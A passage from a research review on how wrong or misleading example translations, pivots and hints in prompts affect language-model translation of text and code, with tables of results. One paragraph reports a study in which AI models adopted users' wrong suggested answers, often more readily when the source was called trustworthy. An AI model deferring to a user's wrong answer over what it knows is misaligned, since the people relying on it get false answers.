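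The models differed widely. BLOOM-7B coped with source-side noise but lost much of its quality with target-side noise, especially in the most harmful order. BLOOMZ-7B did worse in every mixture, and ALMA slightly worse. Llama 2 7B Chat improved in every order except the most harmful one. The Llama 2 7B base model improved with noise, as it had when all the examples were noisy. The researchers report its largest gain when the one noisy example came last, but they describe this as the order with the noise furthest from the test sentence, so it is unclear which order helped the model most.

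The order of the same examples can strongly affect translation quality. Agrawal and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four examples, and the standard deviation was usually half a BLEU point or less. But in one direction between English and Russian, it was 5.72 and 4.64 for two of the three random sets, which averaged 12.48 and 10.92 BLEU. The third set averaged 24.99, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The two poor sets probably contained bad pairs, which did more harm in some positions than in others.

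The last example does not always have the most influence. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of position by having models label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced some of the 32 examples with edited sentences that were also correctly labelled. For instance, they changed "I can say" at the start of a positive sentence to "I can't say" and changed the label to negative. The table gives the percentage of unedited test sentences that each model labelled correctly.

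| Model | First 16 edited | Last 16 edited | First 28 edited | Last 28 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 95.2 | 92.3 | 70.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 91.5 | 98.4 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 89.0 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 98.9 |

The edited examples harmed Llama 2 more when they were at the end, but harmed the two newer models more when they were at the start. Position may affect classification differently from translation. But the translation results on position come from XGLM and models of the Llama 2 and BLOOM families, so they may not hold for newer models.

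### Whether more examples dilute an error

Adding good pairs to a prompt lowers the share of bad ones. Drawing more pairs from the same collection does not, on average, but it does make an extreme share less likely. If a fraction $p$ of the collection is bad, the chance that at least six of eight random pairs are bad is

$$P(X \geq 6) = \sum_{j=6}^{8} \binom{8}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{8-j}$$

In the reversal test, XGLM's score collapsed when roughly six of the eight examples were reversed. The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found that about 24% of ParaCrawl's pairs were not correct. A single random pair from such a collection has a 24% chance of being bad, but the chance that at least six of eight are bad is only about 0.3%. In WikiMatrix, where 76% of pairs were not correct, that chance is about 70%, so using eight examples instead of one lowers the risk only slightly. This calculation assumes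 that faulty pairs have the same effect as reversed ones, which nobody has tested.

Extra examples can also lower quality for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues found that XGLM's scores rose quickly from one to eight examples, then levelled off, and had usually fallen by the time the prompt contained 32 examples. They saw the same pattern whether they chose the examples at random or by similarity to the test sentence.

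Salim and colleagues used far more examples, up to about a million tokens, for Javanese and Sundanese. They tested two models built for long prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and Nemotron-8B-UltraLong. Most of the gain came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Their sample prompt fits eight sentence pairs into about 1,000 tokens, so this range is roughly 130 to 500 pairs.

The best length depended on the model. With English translations in the examples, Qwen reached its best chrF++ scores at 65,000 to 262,000 tokens, and Nemotron at 8,000 to 32,000. Scores fell when the examples filled between half and all of the maximum prompt length. Qwen's scores sometimes dropped to or below the zero-shot baseline, and its outputs became much longer. The researchers suggest that the models' attention was spread over too many examples, but they did not test this. Both models are small. In tests by Lu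 and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better with 1,000 examples than with none.

Salim and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to their prompts, but one of the eight pairs in the sample prompt is faulty. Its Javanese side begins with an English instruction to write a more complex sentence, which the English side lacks. The longer prompts drew on the same collection, so they probably had a similar share of faulty pairs. The fall in quality therefore cannot show whether errors build up or become diluted. A direct test would add clean pairs to a fixed number of wrong ones and track the errors in the output.

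### Correct examples that do harm

A correct example translation can also make the output much worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation*, put the same four human-translated pairs before every test sentence, whatever its subject. They translated from English into five languages with two sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives COMET scores, and those for Zulu and Swahili come from a version of COMET for African languages.

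| Target language | 8B, no examples | 8B, four fixed pairs | 70B, no examples | 70B, four fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 72.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Khmer | 62.0 | 65.0 | 72.7 | 51.1 |
| Pashto | 53.9 | 57.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Zulu | 23.3 | 24.7 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| Swahili | 60.6 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 |

The fixed pairs helped the smaller model in all five languages but lowered the larger model's Khmer score by 21.6 points. The examples consistently did harm in ten tests with different fixed pairs, each on 100 sentences, so the drop was not the result of one unlucky choice. All the outputs were in Khmer, but their average length rose from 242 to 439 tokens, and the model sometimes repeated the same strings for different test sentences.

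Lee and colleagues suspect that the examples were too unrelated to the test sentences. In their alternative method, the model writes ten English sentences similar to the test sentence. A filter keeps four that are close to the test sentence but differ from one another, and the model translates them to make the examples. On a reference-free metric, these Khmer pairs scored only 65.3, against 85.6 for the human ones. Yet translations made with them in the prompt had a COMET score of 72.4, almost the same as with no examples.

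Lack of relevance cannot be the whole explanation. In the Nepali experiment, the English sides of the fixed pairs overlapped just as little with the test sentences, yet the examples helped slightly. Fixed pairs also helped the smaller model in Khmer. Something about Khmer in the larger model must have contributed, but the researchers did not identify the cause.

If a model scores below its zero-shot baseline when the prompt contains wrong translations, the errors may not be the cause, because correct examples can also lower the score, as in the Khmer result. A fairer comparison is with a prompt that pairs the same source sentences with correct translations.

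Qiu and colleagues separate an example's correctness from its usefulness. Correctness depends only on the pair itself. To measure usefulness, they compare the model's error rate with and without the example, so the result also depends on the test sentences and the other examples. In the film-review task, Llama 2 7B Chat labelled 96.4% of the sentences correctly with no examples and 100% with 32 ordinary ones. With edited but correctly labelled examples, its accuracy fell as follows:

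| Share of examples edited | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 95.0% |
| 75% | 80.3% |
| 100% | 56.9% |

As in the reversal test, most of the loss in accuracy came after half the examples had changed. When the researchers replaced all the example sentences with unrelated facts, such as the sun rising in the east, accuracy fell only to 85.6%. Examples that resembled the test sentences but followed a different pattern did more harm than irrelevant ones.

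The edited examples affected larger recent models much less. With all 32 examples edited, Gemma 4 31B still labelled 99.9% of the sentences correctly and Qwen3.5 27B 99.4%, while the smallest Gemma 4 model fell from 99.8% to 83.2%. On harder logic problems, distracting facts in all eight examples lowered accuracy by only about one point for the two large models and about six for Llama 3.1 8B. In the Khmer test, however, the larger Llama model failed and the smaller one improved.

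## A wrong pivot or a wrong target in a two-step prompt

The examples in the prompts described so far were independent of each other, but examples can also be linked. If one pairs a German sentence with its English translation, and the next pairs that English sentence with a Spanish one, the two together provide a German-to-Spanish translation. An error in either step can make that translation wrong. Chitale and colleagues tested linked examples of this kind on the six models from their noise experiments.

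### One sentence in four prompts

Each prompt held two examples. The first went from language X into English and the second from English into language Y. The model then had to translate from X into Y, a direction for which the prompt gave no example. With the pharmacy sentence, and with Spanish as language Y for ease of reading, a prompt with correct links looks like this:

```
Translate this from German into English:
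German: Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr.
English: The pharmacy closes at six o'clock.

Translate this from English into Spanish:
English: The pharmacy closes at six o'clock.
Spanish: La farmacia cierra a las seis.

Translate this from German into Spanish:
German: Die Apotheke schließt um sechs Uhr.
Spanish:
```

The actual languages were Czech, German and Russian for the three models of the Llama 2 family, and Bengali, Hindi and Tamil for the three of the BLOOM family. English was always the pivot. The researchers compared the correct chain with three faulty ones, in which the English text, the target text or both were wrong. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so the four prompts differ only in these lines:

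| Condition | English line of both examples | Spanish line of the second example |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned | The pharmacy closes at six o'clock. | La farmacia cierra a las seis. |
| Pivot wrong | Take the tablets after meals. | La farmacia cierra a las seis. |
| Target wrong | The pharmacy closes at six o'clock. | Tome las pastillas después de las comidas. |
| Both wrong | Take the tablets after meals. | Tome las pastillas después de las comidas. |

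Two details of the table are guesses. The table repeats the wrong English sentence in both examples because the template has one placeholder for the English text of both. In the last row, the wrong English and wrong Spanish sentences are translations of each other, so the second example is a correct pair. If the two were unrelated, both examples would be wrong. Chitale and colleagues do not specify whether these sentences match or how they chose the wrong sentences.

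### What a copier and a chain-follower would write

A model could respond to these prompts in at least four ways:

- A copier repeats the Spanish sentence that is already in the prompt.
- A chain-follower finds the German sentence in the first example, takes the English beside it, finds that English in the second example and writes the Spanish beside it.
- A pivot translator takes the English from the first example but translates it into Spanish itself.
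- An independent translator disregards both examples and translates the German.

The next table shows whether each would produce the Spanish sentence about the pharmacy, which is always correct, or the one about the tablets.

| Condition | Copier | Chain-follower | Pivot translator | Independent translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | Pharmacy | Pharmacy | Pharmacy | Pharmacy |
| Pivot wrong | Pharmacy | Pharmacy | Tablets | Pharmacy |
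| Target wrong | Tablets | Tablets | Pharmacy | Pharmacy |
| Both wrong | Tablets | Tablets | Tablets | Pharmacy |

The copier and the chain-follower write the same thing in every row, so the experiment cannot distinguish a model that connects the two examples from one that merely repeats the nearest Spanish text. It could if the wrong English appeared only in the first example. The chain-follower would then find no match for that English in the second example, while the copier would still repeat the Spanish text.

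If the Spanish in the prompt is also the reference translation, a model that copies it gets a perfect score whenever that Spanish is correct. A model that translates independently might produce "La farmacia cierra a las seis en punto", which is a good translation but scores lower. So if a model's score falls when the pivot is wrong, it may have translated the incorrect English, or it may have detected the conflict, stopped copying the Spanish and translated the German itself.

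### The six models

Chitale and colleagues scored the outputs with chrF++, averaged over the translation directions. They show the scores only in a chart and describe the results in words:

| Model | With a correct chain | With a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B, BLOOMZ-7B, BLOOM-7B-FT | Used the chain | Copied extensively, and a wrong target misled them most |
| ALMA-7B | Used the chain, relying heavily on the English | Copied wrong targets, and also did much worse when the English was wrong |
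| Llama 2 7B | Translated poorly and could not derive the answer | Did worse still |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Translated poorly and did not use the chain | Largely unaffected |

The BLOOM models behaved like the copier or the chain-follower. BLOOM-7B-FT is the most informative of the three because it was further trained on sentence pairs between English and five Indian languages, including 50,000 each for Bengali and Hindi and about 31,000 for Tamil. This training covered both links of every chain in the test, so the model should have been able to detect a false one. It had also been the most robust model of its family against noise in the examples. Yet it still copied a fluent but false translation.

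ALMA did badly with either a wrong pivot or a wrong target, so it does not fit any single column of the table of strategies. A wrong pivot would not have hurt a model that only copied the translation in the prompt, since that translation was still correct, and a wrong target would not have hurt a model that only translated from the pivot. ALMA may have used the English sentence to determine whether the chain applied to the test sentence, then copied the target side without comparing it with the English. This would explain both drops in score, but the average scores cannot confirm it.

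For the two remaining Llama models, a stable score is weak evidence of robustness. Llama 2 7B Chat withstood the false links because it had not used the correct ones either. Its prompt was also laid out differently. The model did badly with the whole prompt in one block, so the researchers gave it each example as a separate exchange and put the task description in the system message. They do not explain how they fitted the three instructions of a chain into this layout. Separating the two examples may have led the model to treat them as finished and unrelated to the last request, so the layout could explain the result as much as the model itself does.

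Chitale and colleagues do not describe Llama 2 7B quite consistently. They write that every model except the chat version could connect the links to some degree, but also that Llama 2 7B could not derive answers from a correct chain. Its scores had little room to fall, but they still fell when the chain was wrong.

The comparison has no condition without examples, so it cannot show whether the wrong chains made the BLOOM models and ALMA translate worse than they would with no examples or only removed the advantage of having the answer in the prompt. The researchers also do not report how many outputs were copied. They conclude that a good model would use its prior knowledge to decide how far to trust the prompt, and that small models of that time could not. Their description of the outputs supports this conclusion for the models that copied.

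### Whether a wrong pivot is an error

Chitale and colleagues label both the correct chain and the wrong pivot "unperturbed" when they define their four conditions, and say that only the two conditions with a wrong target contain misinformation. This is odd, since a pair that matches a German sentence about a pharmacy with an English one about tablets is plainly false. They also treat the wrong English as a perturbation in the results, when they describe its effect on ALMA.

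The label makes sense if it refers to the two ends of the chain. When both examples use the same wrong English, the first pairs it with the German and the second pairs it with the right Spanish. The two errors cancel out, so the chain still leads from the German to its correct Spanish translation. On this view, the Spanish that a model might copy is correct, and only the English in between is wrong.

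The choice affects how to judge a model. If the wrong pivot counts as clean, BLOOM-style copying is the ideal response, and a model that detects the contradiction and produces its own translation will lose points. If the wrong pivot counts as an error, ALMA's fall becomes a second weakness, alongside its copying of wrong targets. The most cautious use of this condition is to diagnose whether a model's output depends on the English at all. It is a poor measure of whether the model resists errors.

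### Whether the answer was in the prompt

The second doubt is whether the test sentence is the same as the sentence in the first example. The worked prompt above assumes it is, so a correct chain already contains the test sentence's translation. The description of the results supports this assumption, since it mentions that ALMA failed although the target translation was in the context, and that Llama 2 7B failed to deduce answers from the context.

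But in their overview of the data, Chitale and colleagues list different collections for the examples and the test sentences. For this experiment, the examples come from the development set of FLORES-200, an extended version of FLORES-101. The Llama 2 models are tested on the FLORES-200 test set, and the BLOOM models on IN22-Gen, a collection in 22 Indian languages. If that is right, the example and the test sentence might be about unrelated topics, such as a pharmacy and a football match.

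The template uses the same placeholder for the source text of the first example and for the test sentence. This does not show that the two sentences are the same, because the standard template from the other experiments also uses one placeholder for both, and there the sentences certainly differ.

| | Same sentence in example and test | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| What a correct chain offers | The answer | The task, and perhaps some vocabulary |
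| Score of a copier with a correct chain | Perfect | Very low |
| What a wrong target does | Replaces the answer with a false one | Creates a mismatched pair |
| Closest earlier experiment | None | Mismatched pairs |

The scale of the charts favours the first reading. The chart of these results runs up to 80 chrF++, while the one for ordinary examples, in which the same models also translated between languages other than English, stops at 40. Axis length is weak evidence, but models that wrote their own translations would hardly have needed an axis twice as long. The word "copying" also supports this reading. If the sentences differed, copying would have ruined the scores even with a correct chain, and it would be hard to understand why a model is described as using the links successfully.

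The two accounts would be consistent if the researchers built a correct chain around each test sentence and took only the wrong text from the development set. They could have done this because both test collections hold the same sentences in many languages. This is a guess, which readers could check against the scripts and altered data that Chitale and colleagues planned to release.

If the first reading is correct, the experiment shows what happens when the prompt already contains a translation of the exact test sentence. A model is most likely to copy a wrong translation under this condition, which resembles a translation memory with an exact match more than a prompt with a few loosely similar pairs. A model that copies an exact match might not copy from an example that only resembles the test sentence.

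### Chains in newer models

Llama 2 7B could not use even a correct chain, but some later models can. Frontull and Ströhle (2025), in *Compensating for Data with Reasoning*, translated between two written standards of Ladin, a Romance language of northern Italy. The standards are those of the Val Badia and Gherdëina valleys, which together have about 20,000 speakers. Both standards have sentence pairs with Italian, so Italian can serve as the pivot.

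Their method builds a chain for each fragment of the test sentence, meaning a run of up to seven words. A program finds up to three Gherdëina sentences that contain the fragment, together with their Italian translations. It then searches the other collection for Italian sentences that share fragments with those translations, and adds these with their Val Badia versions. For *suvënz*, the Gherdëina word for "often", the first search returns an Italian sentence with *spesso*. The second returns a different Italian sentence with *spesso*, whose Val Badia translation contains *gonot*. The researchers excluded cases in which the whole Italian sentence appeared in both collections, so the model had to work out which words corresponded and had no complete answer to copy.

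Sample outputs from DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o show how such a chain can succeed or fail. One model got from *suvënz* to the Italian *spesso* and then to *gonot*. Another stopped at the Italian word and looked for something similar. The third missed the Val Badia translation, *gonot*, a few lines higher in the prompt and suggested keeping the word as *sovenz*.

The BLEU scores for translation from Val Badia into Gherdëina, on 175 sentences, show how much the older and newer models differed:

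| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10.52 | 11.15 |
| 16 random direct pairs | 10.39 | 12.21 |
| Chains through Italian | 10.78 | 16.19 |
| Direct pairs that share fragments with the sentence | 13.91 | 25.46 |

GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from the chains. Leaving the text untranslated would have scored 12.9, because the two standards are similar. GPT-4o gained 5 points from the chains, but 14 from direct pairs chosen in the same way. Frontull and Ströhle found significant gains from chains only in models with stronger reasoning abilities, and even those models gained much less from a correct pivot than from direct pairs.

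All the examples in this study were correct, so it does not show how the newer models treat a false link. It does make it plausible that wrong Italian between *suvënz* and *gonot* would mislead only a model that can connect the two words. Even that model may avoid the error if the same reasoning ability helps it notice that the link is false.

### Pivots that the model writes itself

In everyday use, the model often writes the intermediate English translation itself. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, introduced pivot prompting. They asked ChatGPT to translate each sentence into English and then into the target language, in one reply.

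The older method uses a separate system for each step. With $x$ for the source sentence, $z$ for the pivot and $y$ for the final translation, it works like this:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} P(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid \hat{z})$$

The second system never sees $x$, so it cannot recover anything the English has lost. Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) note in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* that this loss can be substantial. The German *Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nach dem Essen ein* addresses the patient formally. "Take the tablets after meals" does not show this, so a system translating only the English into Spanish has to guess between the formal *tome* and the informal *toma*.

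In pivot prompting, one model writes both translations, and the source remains in the prompt:

$$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

The last factor contains both $x$ and $z$, so the model can take the formal address from the German and the meaning of a difficult word from the English. If its English translation is wrong, the model can use the German to correct the error, but it may instead follow its own mistake, since the English is now part of the prompt like any other text.

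How often the detour pays can be expressed with three quantities. Let $q$ be the chance that the pivot is correct, $s_c$ the chance of a correct final translation after a correct pivot, and $s_w$ the same chance after a wrong one. The overall chance of success is

$$S = q\, s_c + (1 - q)\, s_w$$

In the two-system method, $s_w$ is close to zero. In pivot prompting, it can be higher by the rate at which the model corrects its own English translation.

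Jiao and colleagues compared the two routes as a whole, without measuring $s_w$. They used only 50 sentences from FLORES-101 for each direction, because they could then use ChatGPT only through its web page. The table gives BLEU scores.

| System | German to Chinese | Romanian to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2022, direct | 34.46 | 30.84 |
| ChatGPT, January 2023, direct | 30.76 | 27.51 |
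| ChatGPT, January 2023, through English | 34.68 | 34.19 |
| GPT-4, March 2023, direct | 38.16 | 37.84 |

Going through English raised the January scores by 3.9 and 6.7 points, though for German the gain only made up for a decline since December. The researchers saw that direct translation had left out words and that going through English restored many of them. The Romanian outputs grew from 93% to 98% of the reference length. So, on average, any errors in ChatGPT's English lowered the scores less than the omissions would have.

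Two months later, GPT-4 translated better without a pivot than ChatGPT had with one. A pivot through English adds less when the model already translates well directly, but the English may still contain an error. This weakens the case for writing out a pivot for widely used languages. The case is stronger for languages the model handles poorly, but the model is also more likely to get the pivot wrong when translating them.

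### Pivots supplied with the sentence

A prompt can also include an existing translation of the test sentence into a related language, called the pivot. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests this for translation from English into Konkani, with Marathi as the pivot, and into Tunisian Arabic, with Modern Standard Arabic as the pivot. The pivot text came from the same multilingual collections as the references, so the model did not have to produce it, and any benefit from a pivot should appear in this setup.

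They tested Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B and TowerInstruct 7B. Each example was a set of three sentences, one each in English, the pivot language and the target language, retrieved for its similarity in meaning to the test sentence. The table gives chrF++ scores with the best number of examples for each entry.

| Prompt | Konkani, Hermes | Konkani, Tower | Tunisian, Hermes | Tunisian, Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
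| No examples | 1.30 | 0.69 | 24.32 | 17.62 |
| Examples without a pivot | 29.62 | 21.25 | 24.32 | 20.74 |
| Examples with a pivot | 30.34 | 17.66 | 24.31 | 20.63 |

Nearly all of the improvement for Konkani came from the examples. Without them, the models tended to write something closer to Marathi or Hindi. The pivot raised the score by less than a point for Hermes and lowered it by almost four for Tower.

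The significance tests are less favourable to the pivot than this table. Ramasethu and colleagues compared prompts with and without the pivot, using the same number of examples, to test whether it improved the translation. None of the comparisons showed a significant improvement. In three of the five Konkani comparisons on chrF++, the p-value was 1.0, which in a one-sided test like this means that the pivot did worse in practically every resampling of the test sentences. The test results are also inconsistent with the table. With one example, Hermes scored 30.34 with the pivot, which was 0.89 points lower than without it according to the tests. That implies a score of about 31.2 without the pivot, but the best such score listed is 29.62. The safest conclusion is that even a correct pivot did not reliably help these small models.

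The researchers also checked whether the models had simply reproduced the pivot. The outputs shared few character sequences with it, and for Tower's Konkani the overlap stayed below 11 on the chrF scale. That rules out large-scale copying of Marathi text into the Konkani, which one would expect between two related languages, but the models could still have copied the pivot's meaning. If the Marathi had named tablets where the English had drops, a model could have written the Konkani word for tablets without sharing any letter sequence with the Marathi. Detecting this would require an experiment using pivots with known errors.

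### Wrong intermediate programs

Translation between programming languages offers a clearer test because a computer can run the result. In *Explain-then-Translate*, Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 translate about 160 short Python programs into other languages and counted a translation as correct if it passed automatic tests. In some experiments, the prompt included a version of the program in a third language as the pivot.

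Their first analysis seemed to show that errors in the pivot had little effect. They let the model write a pivot program, sorted the problems by whether that program worked, and compared the resulting Java programs with direct translations. The table gives the percentage of Java programs that passed.

| Pivot | Pivot correct: direct | Pivot correct: through pivot | Pivot wrong: direct | Pivot wrong: through pivot |
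|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 86 | 81 | 42 | 31 |
| Bash | 82 | 89 | 70 | 74 |
| R | 85 | 77 | 71 | 68 |

Going through Bash improved results whether or not the Bash program worked, and going through C++ or R worsened them either way. But sorting the problems by whether the intermediate program worked also separated easy problems from hard ones. Direct translation succeeded only 42% of the time where the C++ version was wrong, against 86% elsewhere. Any real collection of pivot translations has the same problem, because the sentences with errors are likely to be the harder ones.

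Tang and colleagues therefore chose the pivots themselves. For each problem, they looked for both a working and a failing program among the model's outputs and put one or the other in the prompt. This resembles the wrong-pivot condition of Chitale and colleagues, except that the wrong pivot is a failed attempt at the right program rather than something unrelated. Some of the failing programs were stubs, with a comment such as "write your code here" in place of the solution, and the model often responded to these with another stub. The last column excludes such outputs.

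| Route from Python | Direct | Correct pivot | Wrong pivot | Wrong pivot, without stubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Java through PHP | 76.0 | 80.3 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| To Java through Racket | 76.0 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| To PHP through Java | 68.4 | 79.7 | 43.0 | 48.9 |
| To PHP through Racket | 68.4 | 69.6 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| To Racket through Java | 31.3 | 40.8 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| To Racket through PHP | 31.3 | 37.9 | 8.3 | 21.8 |

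A wrong pivot gave worse results than a correct one on every route, and worse results than no pivot on every route but one, where the two were level. The original Python program was in the prompt each time, so the model could have ignored the faulty version. The stubs are the clearest case of an error being passed on. The model can translate most of these programs directly, but it failed on many of them because the pivot was unfinished.

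The harm also depended on the pivot language, and was small for wrong Racket programs but large for wrong Java and PHP programs. Racket is rare in training data, and a Racket program may fail over a detail of the language even though its logic is sound. A failing Java program is perhaps more likely to contain a mistake in its logic, which would carry over into the translation. When Java was the pivot for PHP, 38% of the outputs after a wrong pivot ran but gave wrong results, compared with 13% after a correct one. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

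These figures give rough values for the formula above. For Java through PHP, $s_c$ is 0.803 and $s_w$ is 0.35. Direct translation into PHP succeeds 68.4% of the time, which can stand for $q$. The expected success is then

$$S = 0.684 \times 0.803 + 0.316 \times 0.35 \approx 0.66$$

This is well below the 76% of direct translation, and the PHP version would have to be correct about nine times in ten for the two-step route to match that figure. In the opposite direction, from Python through Java to PHP, the same calculation gives about 71%, slightly above the 68.4% of direct translation. The estimates are crude because the failing programs chosen for the experiment may not be typical. Still, they show that a pivot can improve accuracy despite its own errors when the model is stronger in the pivot language than in the target language, but may not when the model is weaker in it.

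### Errors that resemble the truth

Tang and colleagues also used English explanations as the intermediate step, having the model describe the Python program in a few sentences before translating it. They replaced the correct explanation with that of another program, chosen either at random or for its similarity to the original. The table shows the change from direct translation, in percentage points.

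| Explanation | Java | PHP | Swift | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +6.9 | +8.6 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Of a random program | +3.8 | +6.1 | +3.1 | +5.1 |
| Of a similar program | −0.2 | +5.3 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

An explanation of the wrong program still helped if it was obviously irrelevant. One that almost fitted removed the whole benefit for Java and Racket, leaving both 0.2 points below direct translation. Swift lost most of the benefit, and PHP kept more than half. Wrong explanations were much less harmful than most wrong programs. The researchers suggest that a faulty program does so much damage because it means almost the same as the original.

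The pattern recurred when the wrong translation was an ordinary example. The prompt then held one finished translation of a different program, either the same one for every problem or one retrieved for its similarity to the test program.

| Example | Java | PHP | Perl | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, correct | 82.1 | 78.5 | 70.1 | 41.7 |
| Fixed, wrong | 78.4 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 40.8 |
| Similar, correct | 83.5 | 78.9 | 68.4 | 46.7 |
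| Similar, wrong | 67.2 | 61.3 | 54.3 | 36.1 |

The row for similar but wrong examples is hard to compare with the others because it covers only the problems for which the model had produced a failing translation of the retrieved program, and these were probably harder than average. For PHP, that left 80 of 161 problems. Racket gives the fairest comparison, since 154 of 161 remained. In Racket, a wrong translation lowered the score by 10.6 points if the example resembled the test program and by 0.9 if it did not.

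If the same holds for ordinary language, the unrelated sentences in a misaligned chain are easier for the model to ignore than subtler errors. A pivot that wrongly gives the pharmacy's closing time as seven would be more likely to mislead the model than one about tablets, because everything in it except the hour matches the source. GPT-3.5's results on code are only indirect evidence for this, because a single wrong line can make a whole program fail its tests, whereas a sentence with the wrong hour is still mostly right.

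## Copying, correcting and ignoring a wrong translation

When a prompt contains a wrong translation, a model can copy the error, correct it or ignore the supplied translation. One output often fits more than one of these descriptions, so a researcher needs three outputs for the same test sentence to tell them apart: one with no translation supplied, one with a correct translation and one with a wrong translation.

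### Three outputs for one sentence

Suppose the test sentence is *Nehmen Sie die Tropfen vor dem Schlafengehen ein*. With no translation of it in the prompt, the model writes "Take the drops at bedtime." Other prompts include either a correct translation, "Take the drops before going to bed", or a wrong one that has "tablets" instead of "drops".

| Response | Nothing supplied | Correct translation supplied | Wrong translation supplied |
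|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Take the drops at bedtime. | Take the drops before going to bed. | Take the tablets before going to bed. |
| Correcting | Take the drops at bedtime. | Take the drops before going to bed. | Take the drops before going to bed. |
| Ignoring | Take the drops at bedtime. | Take the drops at bedtime. | Take the drops at bedtime. |

The words "before going to bed" show whether the model corrected the wrong translation or ignored it. They come from that translation, so a model that writes them but names the right medicine has corrected it. If the model would have used the same words on its own, correcting and ignoring would produce the same output. To count corrections, an experimenter therefore needs wrong translations that also contain a harmless phrase the model would not have chosen by itself.

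Average scores hide more than single outputs do. The next table gives invented percentages for how often four imaginary models name the right medicine.

| Model | Nothing supplied | Correct translation supplied | Wrong translation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses correct translations and rejects wrong ones | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Makes no use of the prompt | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Copies whatever it finds | 60 | 90 | 10 |
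| Copies whatever it finds, in a language it barely knows | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Wrong translations leave the scores of three of the four models unchanged, but only the first model distinguishes them from correct ones. The column for correct translations shows that the second model gains nothing from them, like Llama 2 7B Chat in the pivot test. The last model is harder to tell apart from the first, because its scores also rise with correct translations and hold steady with wrong ones. They hold steady because the errors it copies replace errors it would have made anyway.

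Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found this ambiguity in current models, though in question answering rather than translation. They put a suggested answer into the prompt. The suggestion was wrong on half the questions, where the model already knew the answer, and right on the other half, where the model had been wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much harder to mislead partly because it seldom changed its answer at all.

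### Context adoption rate

Sun and colleagues designed a measure that looks at the supplied material directly. Their context adoption rate (CAR) compares the output $y$, written with a piece of context $c$ in the prompt, with the output $y_0$ that the same model writes without it:

$$\mathrm{CAR}(c, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \notin y_0 \text{ and } c \in y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

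An output scores 1 if it contains an element of the context that the earlier translation lacked, and 0 otherwise. If the context $c$ is the false statement that *Tropfen* means "tablets", then "Take the tablets at bedtime" scores 1 and "Take the drops at bedtime" scores 0. The adoption rate is the average score over many sentences. When the context is wrong, a high rate means that the model often copied the error. A low rate could mean that the model corrected the error or that it ignored the context, since both score 0.

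The symbol $\in$ stands for a judgement about meaning, which Sun and colleagues left to another model, GPT-4o-mini. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 200 outputs:

| | Judge: not adopted | Judge: adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: not adopted | 18 | 6 |
| Humans: adopted | 31 | 145 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 163 outputs, or 82%, but a judge that always answered "adopted" would have agreed on 176. Sun and colleagues point out that most of the errors were missed adoptions, and conclude that the true rates are at least as high as the measured ones. This holds only when adoption is common, because the judge missed 18% of the real adoptions but wrongly reported adoption in 6 of the 24 cases without it. With the same error rates, a model that adopted the context 10% of the time would appear to do so about 31% of the time. The measure overstates true rates below roughly 59%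 and understates those above, although 24 cases are too few to estimate that threshold precisely.

### Hints about idioms

Sun and colleagues used this measure in the most detailed study so far of how models translate with false information in the prompt. They sampled 200 sentences containing idioms for each of ten translation directions: into English from Hindi, Persian, Finnish, Japanese, French, Korean, Russian and German, and from English into Persian and German. Each prompt contained one sentence and, in most conditions, a hint about the idiom's meaning.

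These hints are directly about words in the test sentence, like glossary entries, whereas a model has to determine whether any part of a full example applies to that sentence. Models may therefore follow wrong hints more readily than wrong examples.

A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the false hints. It made the distorted ones by replacing one noun in a literal translation of the idiom. The table shows the hints for the Finnish idiom *kankkulan kaivoon* and the average fidelity of the translations over all ten directions. Fidelity measures how well a translation conveys the idiom's meaning, on a scale from 0 to 3.

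| Hint | Example | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Reordered | drain the down | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Distorted | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

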